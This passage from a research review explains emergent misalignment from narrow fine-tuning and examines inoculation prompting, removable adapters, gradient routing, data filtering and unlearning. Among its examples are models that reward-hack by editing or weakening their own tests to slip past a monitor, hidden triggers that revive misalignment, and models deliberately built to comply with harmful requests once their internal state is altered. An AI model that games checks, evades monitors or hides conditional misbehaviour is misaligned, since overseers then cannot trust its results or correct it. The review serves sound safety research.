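To find out why ordinary training reaches the broad solution, Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and broad solutions of the same size. They trained three pairs, each changing only layer 24 of a 48-layer model. One pair used steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to the model's internal state. Another used very small adapters, and the third used larger ones.

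The team measured efficiency by the loss a solution achieves for a given size of change. They measured size by the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. They scaled each solution up and down and recorded its loss on the medical data at each norm. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than that of the broad solutions.

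They measured stability by adding noise to the trained weights:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

Here x is the original set of weights, y is noise at right angles to x, ε sets the amount of noise, and x′ is the resulting set of weights. For example, when ε is 0.6, x′ is 0.8x + 0.6y. If y is as long as x, x′ also has that length. At every noise level, the loss on the medical data rose more for the narrow solutions than for the broad ones.

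Then the team took steering vectors and adapters that had learned the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and continued training them on the bad medical advice. Both became broadly misaligned. Conversely, adding the penalty to a broadly misaligned model eventually made it narrowly misaligned.

Gradient descent could therefore move in either direction between the narrow and broad variants, and the loss determined where it settled. If the narrow variant had been a local minimum of the medical loss, gradient descent would have tended to stay there, but the loss decreased towards the broad variant. Of the four reasons why a bundle may persist, this is the one where the optimiser can reach the harmless variant but training leads to the harmful one.

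Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for a narrow solution without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and varied how the size of the training steps changed over time. No run was clearly better aligned than another with similar or higher training loss. Across most of their models and datasets, lower training loss went with more misalignment. Changing the step size alone may not be enough to reach the narrow solution.

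Soligo and colleagues also found that the broad solution changes a model's predictions on pretraining text more than a narrow solution of the same norm does. They suggest that pretraining has already made the broad concept important to the model. In a 2025 talk of the same title, Soligo acknowledged that these measures lack a strong theoretical basis, and that the team had neither tested whether they predict how other models will generalise nor run any pretraining experiments.

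### What the penalty explains by itself

Critics of the loss comparison point out that adding any penalty is likely to raise the training loss. If one set of weights gives the lowest possible medical loss, a set chosen partly for its behaviour in other fields can't do better. The narrow solution's higher loss is therefore weak evidence that narrowness itself raises the loss. The noise test is less open to this objection because it compares how fast the loss rises rather than where it starts.

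The objection does not explain why training without the penalty leads to broad misalignment. The medical dataset contains no questions from other fields, so behaviour in those fields has no direct effect on the medical loss. A model that gave bad advice only on medical questions could match the loss of one that gave bad advice everywhere. An explanation must show why training doesn't find this narrow model, or finds the broad one more easily.

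### The cost of a condition

One hypothesis from the team is that a narrow model has to learn a condition, "if the question is medical, give bad advice", and may apply it imperfectly. Language models usually train with cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p for each word, where p is the probability the model gave that word. Confident mistakes therefore add a lot to the loss, even if they are rare.

Suppose a broad model always gives the harmful word in the training data a probability of 0.5. Its average loss is 0.69. A narrow model gives that word a probability of 0.6 on 95 per cent of medical questions, but on the other 5 per cent it fails to apply the condition and gives the word only 0.001. The narrow model's average probability for the harmful word is higher, at 0.57, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.83. Training would therefore favour the broad model.

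Some questions are ambiguous, even though language models recognise medical questions easily and could treat doubtful cases as medical. For example, a question about jaw pain might be medical or dental. If a model were 95 per cent sure that the question was medical and so reduced the probability of the harmful word by 5 per cent, its loss on that word would rise by about 0.05. A broad model would avoid even this small increase.

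If the hypothesis is right, a narrow model should give bad advice less confidently as a question becomes less clearly medical, but the team has not reported a test of this. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, found that when every harmful training example carried an explicit cue, misalignment appeared mostly when that cue was present, even though the training data contained no good examples. This suggests that a condition can be easy for a model to learn when it is unambiguous.

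### A character learned in pretraining

A different explanation involves pretraining. Characters in pretraining text who give dangerous advice often do other harmful things, so a model trained to predict that text can use one bad act as evidence about the whole character. Fine-tuning the model on bad medical advice might then make it act like a malicious person in general.

Bayes' rule shows why more examples of the same kind would not correct the mistake:

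P(broad | data) / P(narrow | data) = [P(data | broad) / P(data | narrow)] × [P(broad) / P(narrow)]

Suppose generally malicious characters are a thousand times as common in pretraining text as characters who are malicious only about medicine. If both would write the same bad medical advice, the ratio in the first bracket on the right is 1, so the broad character remains a thousand times as likely no matter how many medical examples the model sees. The security-course result fits this account, because a well-meaning teacher might also write flawed code for such a course. Inoculation prompting relies on a similar change of context.

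This is an analogy for how training might work, and gradient descent need not follow Bayes' rule. But other experiments show models adopting whole characters from limited evidence. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models that began to act like someone from the nineteenth century after being fine-tuned on archaic bird names. In the paper's own experiments, fine-tuning on stories about human characters transferred some of the characters' traits to the assistant.

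Nadaf looked for such a character inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answers under prompts describing the speaker as reckless or careful, and recorded how its internal state differed between the two. The directions of this difference overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects, far more than random directions would.

Removing the shared directions from the model's internal state throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. These results are good evidence that the directions help cause broad misalignment in this model. But removing the directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour, so this method does not separate the two lessons.

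Nadaf also tested whether the first training step already moves the model towards misaligned answers, using a gradient dot product like the one discussed earlier. A step on insecure code did so slightly more than a step on the same code presented as teaching material. But a step on ordinary chat pointed even more closely towards misaligned answers, with a cosine of 0.023 compared with 0.019 for insecure code, so the first step alone isn't enough to identify harmful data.

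Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had already been trained as an assistant, so Nadaf's results do not show when the shared structure formed. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits, including evil, appear early in pretraining and persist through later training. Together, the two papers make it plausible that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model has already learned.

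### What the training data has in common

The way researchers made the bad advice might also favour a broad lesson. GPT-4o wrote the datasets from a shared short instruction to give subtly harmful answers. Something equivalent to that instruction might be easier for a model to learn than a more complicated rule about when to follow it.

A single instruction cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues saw broad misalignment after training on chemistry answers that people had posted online. They compared training on the most upvoted and most downvoted answers to the same questions. Both sets caused some misalignment, but the downvoted set caused more. The result for upvoted answers suggests that some of the effect comes from fine-tuning itself, perhaps because it weakens earlier safety training.

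Training data can also cause broad misalignment without containing harmful content. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. As the mathematics answers in the training data became more obviously wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 to over 60 per cent. The same pattern appeared in the other subjects.

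One suggested explanation is that misalignment arises when a model learns to state things it still represents as false. To test this, researchers taught models false versions of 12 facts, using two kinds of dataset. One was generated with an instruction to assert the falsehood without admitting it was false. The other described a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. The second kind made models believe the falsehood more, and it caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

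The two datasets also differ in wording, so belief may not be the only cause. The result could still fit the character explanation, since someone who repeatedly says what they do not believe is a liar. Useful training may also cause misalignment if a developer updates a model's knowledge and the model learns to repeat a new fact, even a true one, without believing it.

### Whether the misalignment is truly broad

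These explanations assume that the harm spreads to unrelated questions. A reader of *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, posting as peter johnson 1, argued that bad medical advice is a short step from bad relationship advice, because both are open-ended advice. The step from insecure code to relationship advice is longer, and the effect there was much weaker. Soligo replied that the disagreement is about definitions, and that she sees a large step from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting a pyramid scheme or murder.

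In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. They measured how far each prompt was from the training data by comparing the original model's internal state on the prompt with its average state on that data. The further a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The team averaged prompts in groups of up to 20, which probably makes the correlation stronger than it would be for individual prompts.

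The data's format also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing its content, misalignment fell by about half on average. It fell in both conversions, so advice is not always the more harmful format.

Li and colleagues also found evidence against a single evil character. Soligo and colleagues had found that models trained on different harmful datasets learn nearly the same direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, but in one model the directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. Removing the medical-advice direction from the medical model cut its misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, whereas removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 per cent. A model may therefore have several overlapping harmful characters, or the idea of a character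 may describe only some cases.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as emergent misalignment. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) argue that a finance model that gives risky financial advice in reply to an open question has merely carried its training topic too far, and that only harm beyond the topic should count. They found less emergent misalignment when they told the automated judge to apply this rule. Betley responded that such errors matter more for comparing the strength of the effect between models than for establishing whether it exists.

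The broadest test so far suggests that the effect is real but uneven. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight harmful behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded test questions from the same field as the training data. For nearly every dataset, they also trained a comparison model on good answers to the same prompts, and these comparison models showed almost no increase in harmful behaviour.

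They scored each increase as a share of the largest increase possible:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r and r′ are the rates of a harmful behaviour before and after fine-tuning. A rise from 10 to 55 per cent, for example, gives a score of 0.5. The average score ranged from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Deception rose substantially in seven of the eight models.

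The usual eight questions can also miss narrower changes. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to those questions on average, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Ministral's high score may partly reflect a loss of ability, since it also did worse on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. It is unclear why Qwen3.8-27B scored near zero. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their adapters left much of the model's unusual architecture unchanged, so a different fine-tuning method might still make it broadly misaligned.

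## Can the side effect be kept out while the capability is being learned?

Developers can often keep most of a harmful side effect out of a model while it learns a useful capability. They can change how the model learns from examples that show both, confine the harm to weights they later delete, or leave harmful examples out. But several of these methods have produced models that behave well in ordinary tests and misbehave when a prompt resembles the training data.

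### Asking for the unwanted trait

In inoculation prompting, developers train the model on prompts with an added instruction to show the unwanted trait, and keep the training answers the same. They drop the instruction when they use the model, and the trait then appears much less often than after ordinary fine-tuning.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested the method on two harmless traits. They rewrote the answers to short mathematics problems in Spanish, all in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 used Spanish and capitals for unrelated questions too. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model answered unrelated questions in English, often in capitals. When they instead added an instruction to use capitals, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

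The fine-tuning data contained no English answers in capitals, so inoculation separated two traits, Spanish and capitals, that always occurred together in the data. The separation was imperfect in GPT-4.1, where inoculating against Spanish also made the model use capitals less. This did not happen in a smaller Qwen model.

The team then tried the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, which contained insecure code, answers that cheat on graded tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. With all three, the instruction greatly reduced misaligned answers to general questions. The models still showed the narrow trait without the instruction. For example, a model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code. Soligo and colleagues needed a KL penalty and extra questions to get a similar result.

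The instruction has to describe the trait. With the insecure-code data, an instruction describing the model's code as often having subtle errors worked well, but a similar one describing the model only as writing code for users did not.

### Why an expected trait changes the weights less

Tan and colleagues suggest that training on a trait changes the weights less if the model already gives that trait a high probability. Let p be the probability the model gives a word in the training answer. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the word's score, the number the network converts into p, is p − 1, so training pushes the score up with a strength of 1 − p. For a Spanish word with a probability of 0.01, the strength is 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the strength falls to 0.1. The capitals remain improbable, so training still teaches them. This is a simplification,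 since a single word can show both traits.

Measurements during training fit this account. When the team inoculated a Qwen model against Spanish, the probability it gave to English answers in capitals rose almost to 1, while the probability of Spanish answers without capitals soon stopped rising. In another experiment, the team first taught the model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well to inoculate against Spanish as a direct instruction to speak it. "You are Alice" was less effective against capitals, so a learned association is not always enough.

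Reducing the pressure to learn a bad behaviour does not teach the good behaviour that should replace it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used greatest common divisor problems to test models that tend to agree with users' false claims. Inoculation rarely led the models to reject the false claim and give the correct answer.

### Inoculation during reinforcement learning

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example by writing a program that passes its tests without solving the problem. An Anthropic fellowship project developed inoculation prompting in parallel with Tan and colleagues and used it against reward hacking.

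Anthropic has also used inoculation in the reinforcement learning of its own production models. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it reduced the broader misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 per cent, a result described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The models still learned to hack, so developers would need another method to prevent that.

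Mallen, who worked on the fellowship project, notes that general instructions worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, whereas fine-tuning on fixed examples required quite specific ones. One such instruction told the model that its code should work only on the provided test case. Developers can write an instruction like this only if they know how the model will cheat. General instructions may be enough in reinforcement learning because the model writes its own answers with the instruction in place, so any cheating it learns from is cheating that the instruction already made fairly likely.

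### Replacing the instruction with an adapter

An instruction that fails to bring out a trait cannot inoculate the model against it. During reinforcement learning, an instruction can also lead the model to try more of the unwanted strategies. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the instruction with a removable set of weights, called an adapter. They first trained one adapter on examples that showed only the unwanted trait. They froze it, attached it to the model, and trained a second adapter on examples that showed both the wanted and unwanted traits. Then they discarded the first adapter and kept the second.

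If W is the original model's weights, H the first adapter and T the second, the model uses W + H + T during the main training, but only T changes. Users receive W + T. Because H already produces the unwanted trait, training pushes T less toward producing it.

One test tried to teach a model to answer in French without teaching it a cipher it did not already know. The team translated the training answers into French, then encoded them by shifting the first letter of each word seven places in the alphabet, the second letter eight, and so on, so that "chat" became "jpjd". Inoculation prompting failed because the model could not use the cipher when instructed to. With the adapter, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although it never saw an unencoded French word during the main training.

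In a second test, the unwanted trait was hate speech, which the model refused to produce when instructed to. In a third, the unwanted trait was agreeing with users' mistakes, and the model had not learned to follow instructions reliably. The adapters were among the best methods at suppressing the unwanted trait in all three tests, and prompting was among the worst overall.

The adapter must be trained on the right trait. A random adapter of the same size made almost no difference, and one trained on an unrelated trait was much less effective. The examples used to train the adapter don't have to resemble the main training data, so developers could reuse one adapter for several tasks.

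Across nine set-ups, the basic adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than prompting did. Versions that adjusted the adapter's strength for each input kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. The margins of error were wide, so it is unclear how much better adapters are than the best alternatives. A KL penalty did worst overall. These tests required the wanted trait to spread to new kinds of questions, and a KL penalty holds back every change outside the training topic, including useful ones.

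### Storing the harm where developers can delete it

Gradient routing assigns part of the network to the harm in advance. Cloud and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that treats training text in three ways:

| Label on the text | What the network computes with | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | All weights | Reserved weights only |
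| Harmless | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| None | All weights | All weights |

After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero. The rest of the network has been trained to work without them, so it should keep its other abilities.

The method can tolerate some labelling errors. Once the reserved weights hold part of the harmful knowledge, further harmful text tends to change those weights even when it has no label. Shilov and colleagues saw this in a model with 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for the harm. When some Spanish stories had no label, routing removed more Spanish than filtering out the labelled stories did, but it also made the model slightly worse at English. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

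They then tried to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. At the same level of general knowledge, the routed model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data, but it needed about 6 per cent more computation to reach that level. Restoring the lost knowledge by fine-tuning took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 85 to 92 million for the filtered models and only 13 million for a model treated with an unlearning method after training.

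In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with a separate module for each sensitive subject, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. A developer could then switch on the virology module for a trusted laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as never training on that subject. One training run could replace five separate runs on filtered data.

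These modules separate subjects, which is easier than separating good and bad uses of the same subject. Switching off virology removes knowledge useful for vaccines along with knowledge useful for weapons. Developers can choose who gets both kinds of knowledge, but this method doesn't let them provide one without the other.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tried to separate a skill from cheating at the same task. They trained Qwen3-8B to combine given numbers into a sum that equals a target. The model also had to return the test that checked its answer, so it could cheat by changing the test. An automatic monitor detected only the crudest cheat, which was to substitute a test that always passes.

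When the team penalised the cheats that the monitor caught, the model stopped using them but learned another. In about 26 per cent of its attempts, it removed the check that each number appears only once. The monitor missed this, so developers relying on it might have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

With routing, the team left the reward unchanged and used the monitor only to decide which weights to update. They added two adapters to the model, and updated only the first on attempts the monitor flagged as cheating and both on all other attempts. They also trained the second adapter alone on programming problems that offered no opportunity to cheat. Before they deleted the first adapter, the model used the crude cheat in up to 38 per cent of attempts. Afterwards it almost never cheated in any way, and its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When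 the team updated both adapters on every attempt and then deleted the first, the model still cheated about 22 per cent of the time.

Ward and colleagues offer three explanations for why undetected cheats disappeared too. The model may not have explored other cheats much because the crude one already earned full reward. The first adapter may have made all cheating more expected, as inoculation does. Or that adapter may have absorbed most of the change whenever the model cheated undetected. The first explanation cannot cover every case, since routing also worked in some tests where the model kept using undetected cheats throughout training. The evidence for the other two is limited.

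Routing can also fail if the model cheats in every attempt, because it then never produces an honest solution to learn from. Some of the useful skill may also end up in the adapter that developers delete. Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties were known to backfire, so their results do not show how often routing would be the better choice.

### Leaving harmful data out

Filtering the training data is the simplest approach, but it works only when the harm and the capability come from different examples. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, removing the Spanish answers would have left no data. In emergent misalignment, no single training example shows the broad harm, so filtering for that harm would remove nothing.

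Filtering suits the pretraining of general models better, because little of the text is dangerous. In the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) conclude from early evidence that filtering may prevent complex harmful behaviour, such as helping to develop weapons, better than simple harmful behaviour, such as writing offensive text. A likely reason is that complex skills require specialised knowledge that a model cannot easily work out from other text, while insults require only common words.

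Accurate filtering is difficult even for complex skills. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous. Using it would remove more than 8 per cent of the training data.

Filters can also miss examples that are harmful only in combination. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the researcher Owain Evans describes fine-tuning a model on 90 harmless personal facts, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The model began to call itself Hitler and express his political views, although the training data contained no politics.

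### When the trait hides behind a trigger

The main objection to several of these methods is that they can hide the harm instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, in which the model gives good answers to ordinary questions but becomes broadly misaligned when a prompt contains cues from its training data.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of the recipes were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money in the maritime industry, it sometimes suggested stealing cargo from ships.

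They found the same pattern with three treatments of insecure code:

| Treatment | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers to prompts with training cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing 20% insecure code with harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Training on 10,000 harmless chats afterwards | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.4% |
| Presenting the code as teaching material | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

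For the first two treatments, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as Python text. For the third, it was a note that the user was preparing a class. The original study found the third treatment effective but did not test it with the cue. The effect also varies between models. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3 per cent of the time in the teaching test.

Inoculation prompts can become triggers. Dubiński and colleagues used the data about Hitler's life, in which the 90 personal questions asked for a distinctive answer format, and added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In tests with the same format, models trained without the instruction called themselves Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Most of the inoculated models almost never did so when given no instruction, but did so nearly every time when given the training instruction again. Some even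 did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters, so a developer could set off the behaviour with an instruction meant to prevent it.

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) argue that part of inoculation's apparent success comes from changing the prompt between training and testing. A model can learn to show any trait mainly when a phrase from its training prompts is present, whatever the phrase means. In some of their seven set-ups, irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about an element or a fictional job, also reduced the traits the model showed later. But in the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts made both traits spread more. Each result comes from a single training run, and Riché and Warncke could not say how much of inoculation's effect the prompt change explains.

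### How clean data can create a trigger

Diluting bad training examples with good ones can make the harmful side effect worse, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples of reward hacking, each with an inoculation prompt. When they tested the model with that prompt, 6.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3 per cent before training. When they replaced four-fifths of the examples with the model's own honest answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary prompt, the rate with the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7 per cent. With an ordinary prompt it stayed at 4.5 per cent.

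The explanation they propose is about which feature of the data the model connects with the trait. If every example contains both the task and the trigger, the model can attribute the trait to either. The task is the larger feature, so a smaller change is enough to attach the trait to it, and the trait then rarely appears in ordinary conversation. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model:

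L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here L is the share of the trait that appears when an ordinary question contains the trigger. The numbers of harmful and clean examples are nₚ and n꜀, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the harmful ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With 5,000 harmful examples, a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to 0.76 if they closely match the harmful ones, but leaves it at 0.03 if they are unrelated.

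One of their experiments closely resembles this calculation. A model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned the name Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. When the team added to the training data 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or none, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the question mentioned Michael. Training for longer on the original lists did not have this effect.

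They chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the close match does not test the formula. The formula also does not explain why one model learned German without clean data when it had enough of the harmful lists, or why the effect disappeared with a simpler optimiser than Adam. The language models were small, and nearly all the experiments trained only adapters. Still, the result is a problem for developers who check each dataset separately, because two datasets that look safe alone can produce a trigger together. It also means that putting an inoculation prompt only on the bad examples in a mixed dataset is risky.

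### How much of the protection is real

Dubiński and colleagues point out that even when these treatments leave a hidden trigger, they often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts and can make it rarer when a trigger is present. In the Hitler experiment, however, the inoculation prompt brought out the character more often than ordinary training had.

Some of inoculation's effect also seems to depend on what the prompt means. Tan and colleagues' models kept writing insecure code when the instruction was absent, while their broader misalignment largely disappeared. If the models had merely tied everything they learned to a familiar phrase, they should have stopped writing insecure code too. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that, in three 6.9-billion-parameter models, strong inoculation cut misaligned answers from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent.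 Prompts that asked for the trait worked better than placebo prompts, and some protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present during the test.

Triggers may also be weaker in reinforcement learning, the kind of training Anthropic used. Dubiński and colleagues used an inoculation prompt while training GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When another model had written the training answers, the prompt later triggered misalignment in 21.6 per cent of answers to general questions. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, as in reinforcement learning, the rate was 11.6 per cent, and similar or opposite prompts no longer triggered any misalignment. Training on self-written answers also reduced triggered misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B.

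Including written reasoning in the training answers also helped. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the triggered rate was 18.4 per cent after ordinary inoculation and 3.1 per cent when reasoning was included. Much of this drop may have another cause, because the rate was only 6.3 per cent when the team deleted the reasoning from the same answers and left its empty markers. None of these experiments used full reinforcement learning.

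Adapters have a more basic advantage, since the weights that produced the unwanted trait during training are absent when people use the model. Riché and colleagues tested whether prompts would trigger the trait if they contradicted the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its key words or mentioned the training topic. Inoculation prompting left strong triggers of these kinds, while the basic adapter added none in three set-ups. An automated search for other triggers also found none for the basic adapter, though they call this weak evidence. The adjustable adapters, which keep more of the wanted trait, left some triggers.

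Routing has had less testing of this kind. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on the work of coding agents, half of which cheated, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating examples. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the routed model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30 per cent of them. This was a single training run, and an explicit request to cheat is different from an innocent phrase that happens to act as a trigger.

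Developers could also try to remove the features that might become triggers. Clarke and colleagues suggest standardising the templates and tags that distinguish one source of training data from another, but have not tested this. Riché and Warncke tried a related idea, using thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt so that the model could not rely on one fixed phrase. This usually restored the wanted trait, but in most set-ups it also brought back some of the unwanted one. With insecure code, it eliminated the benefit of inoculation.

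## Can the side effect be removed after both have been learned?

Developers can usually stop a trained model from showing a harmful side effect in ordinary tests, but a little further training often brings it back. More thorough removal is possible, but it takes more computation or removes useful knowledge related to the harm.

### Three outcomes that look the same

Suppose a model used to explain how to make a toxin but now gives useless answers. The knowledge may be gone, in which case the model would need as much training to regain it as a model that never had it. Or the knowledge may still be in the weights but suppressed, either strongly enough that recovering it takes real effort or so lightly that a few training steps restore it. The model gives the same useless answers to ordinary test questions in all three cases. The conditional triggers described earlier are also a form of suppression,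 because the right prompt brings the behaviour back.

Some tests miss knowledge that a slightly different test would find. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared nine methods for making models that process images and text forget chosen subjects. After one method, Qwen3-VL-8B scored about 2 per cent at recognising the subjects in pictures but still 84 per cent on written questions about them.

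A model can also keep traces of knowledge that no longer shows in its answers. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) looked for forgotten facts in a model's internal layers by testing whether each layer favoured a right answer over a wrong one. After one common method of removing facts, some layers favoured the right answer only about 20 per cent of the time. Without any trace of the facts, the rate would be about 50 per cent, so these layers must still have held information about which answer was correct.

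Relearning speed is a more general test of whether the side effect has been removed. In a toy model, let the harmful output be g × k, where k is stored knowledge and g is a gate that lets it through. Retraining pushes the output towards 1, with the loss ½(gk − 1)² and a step size of 0.1. If the developers only closed the gate, leaving g = 0 and k = 1, the output passes one half after 6 steps. If they reduced both numbers to 0.01, it takes 48 steps. The output starts at practically zero in both cases, but each early training step changes g more when k is large.

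To test whether unlearning has removed the side effect, researchers briefly train the model on examples of the harm and see whether it learns faster than a model that never learned it. They need this comparison because a capable model may learn the harm quickly even the first time. They must also check the model's other abilities, since a model badly damaged by unlearning will relearn slowly too.

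Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that ordinary tests can miss a hidden ability. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's word probabilities in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost identical. When they later trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A similar experiment with arithmetic had the same result. The hidden ability remained even though a loss that measures only outputs had almost nothing left to correct.

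Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, deliberately built models with a hidden weakness of this kind. They took three safety-trained models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and trained each one to keep refusing harmful requests in ordinary use but to comply when the team made a small, fixed change to its internal state. The altered models refused direct harmful requests at least as often as their base models, and a classifier that read the models' internal states could not distinguish the altered models from the base models.

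The team then fine-tuned all the models on harmful examples. The altered models complied with 80 per cent of harmful requests by step 5, the first step the team checked. The base models took 10, 17 and 25 steps on average. The altered models also became compliant sooner than the base models when the harmful examples came from a source the team had not used to build them.

This proves that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. Jiang and colleagues ran the same kind of audit on four released safety-trained models and found no large hidden weakness, although one showed a smaller sign of it. The base models needed at most 25 steps to become harmful, so their own safety training had suppressed the harm without removing it. Orgad and colleagues' deletion of harm weights was also incomplete, since a little fine-tuning partly reversed it.

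### Forgetting one thing and keeping its neighbours

Unlearning is training or editing meant to delete a chosen capability or body of knowledge. Most methods use two sets of examples, a forget set that shows what the model should lose and a retain set that shows what it should keep. The simplest version subtracts one loss from the other:

total loss = L(retain) − L(forget)

Lowering this total makes the model better at the retain examples and worse at the forget examples. The forget term has no stopping point, because cutting the probability of a harmful word from 0.001 to 0.0005 lowers the total as much as cutting it from 0.5 to 0.25. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the harmful answer has become unlikely. Other methods set a definite target. One pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards equal probabilities for every word. Another, representation misdirection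 for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal state on the forget set towards a random direction while holding it steady on the retain set.

By the first-order rule given earlier, a step that raises the forget loss also raises the retain loss whenever the two gradients have a positive dot product. Making a model forget Korean while keeping its English should therefore be fairly easy. Removing the harmful uses of dual-use knowledge, such as virology, while keeping the beneficial ones is much harder.

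In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) built a test for this case from 2,583 pairs of harmful and benign examples covering 68 dual-use concepts. They fine-tuned models on both halves of each pair, then tried to make the models unlearn the harmful half. With the simple subtraction method, the similarity between a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to harmful questions and the harmful reference answers fell from 0.68 to 0.12. But the similarity between its answers to benign questions and their reference answers fell even further, from 0.70 to 0.09.

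None of the four methods tested on models that had learned both uses separated them as well as training on the benign half alone. A model with better separation therefore exists than the ones these methods produced. How well the uses separated depended more on the concept and the model than on the method.

General tests can miss this damage. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, used a language model to write 100 safe questions close to hazardous biology and 100 close to hazardous cybersecurity. Llama-3-8B answered all the safe biology questions correctly before unlearning. After unlearning with each of five methods, it answered between 26 and 48 per cent correctly. With one method, its score on these questions fell from 100 to 48 per cent, but its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 60 to 54 per cent. Human experts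 checked only the cybersecurity questions, but the drops are too large for a few bad questions to explain.

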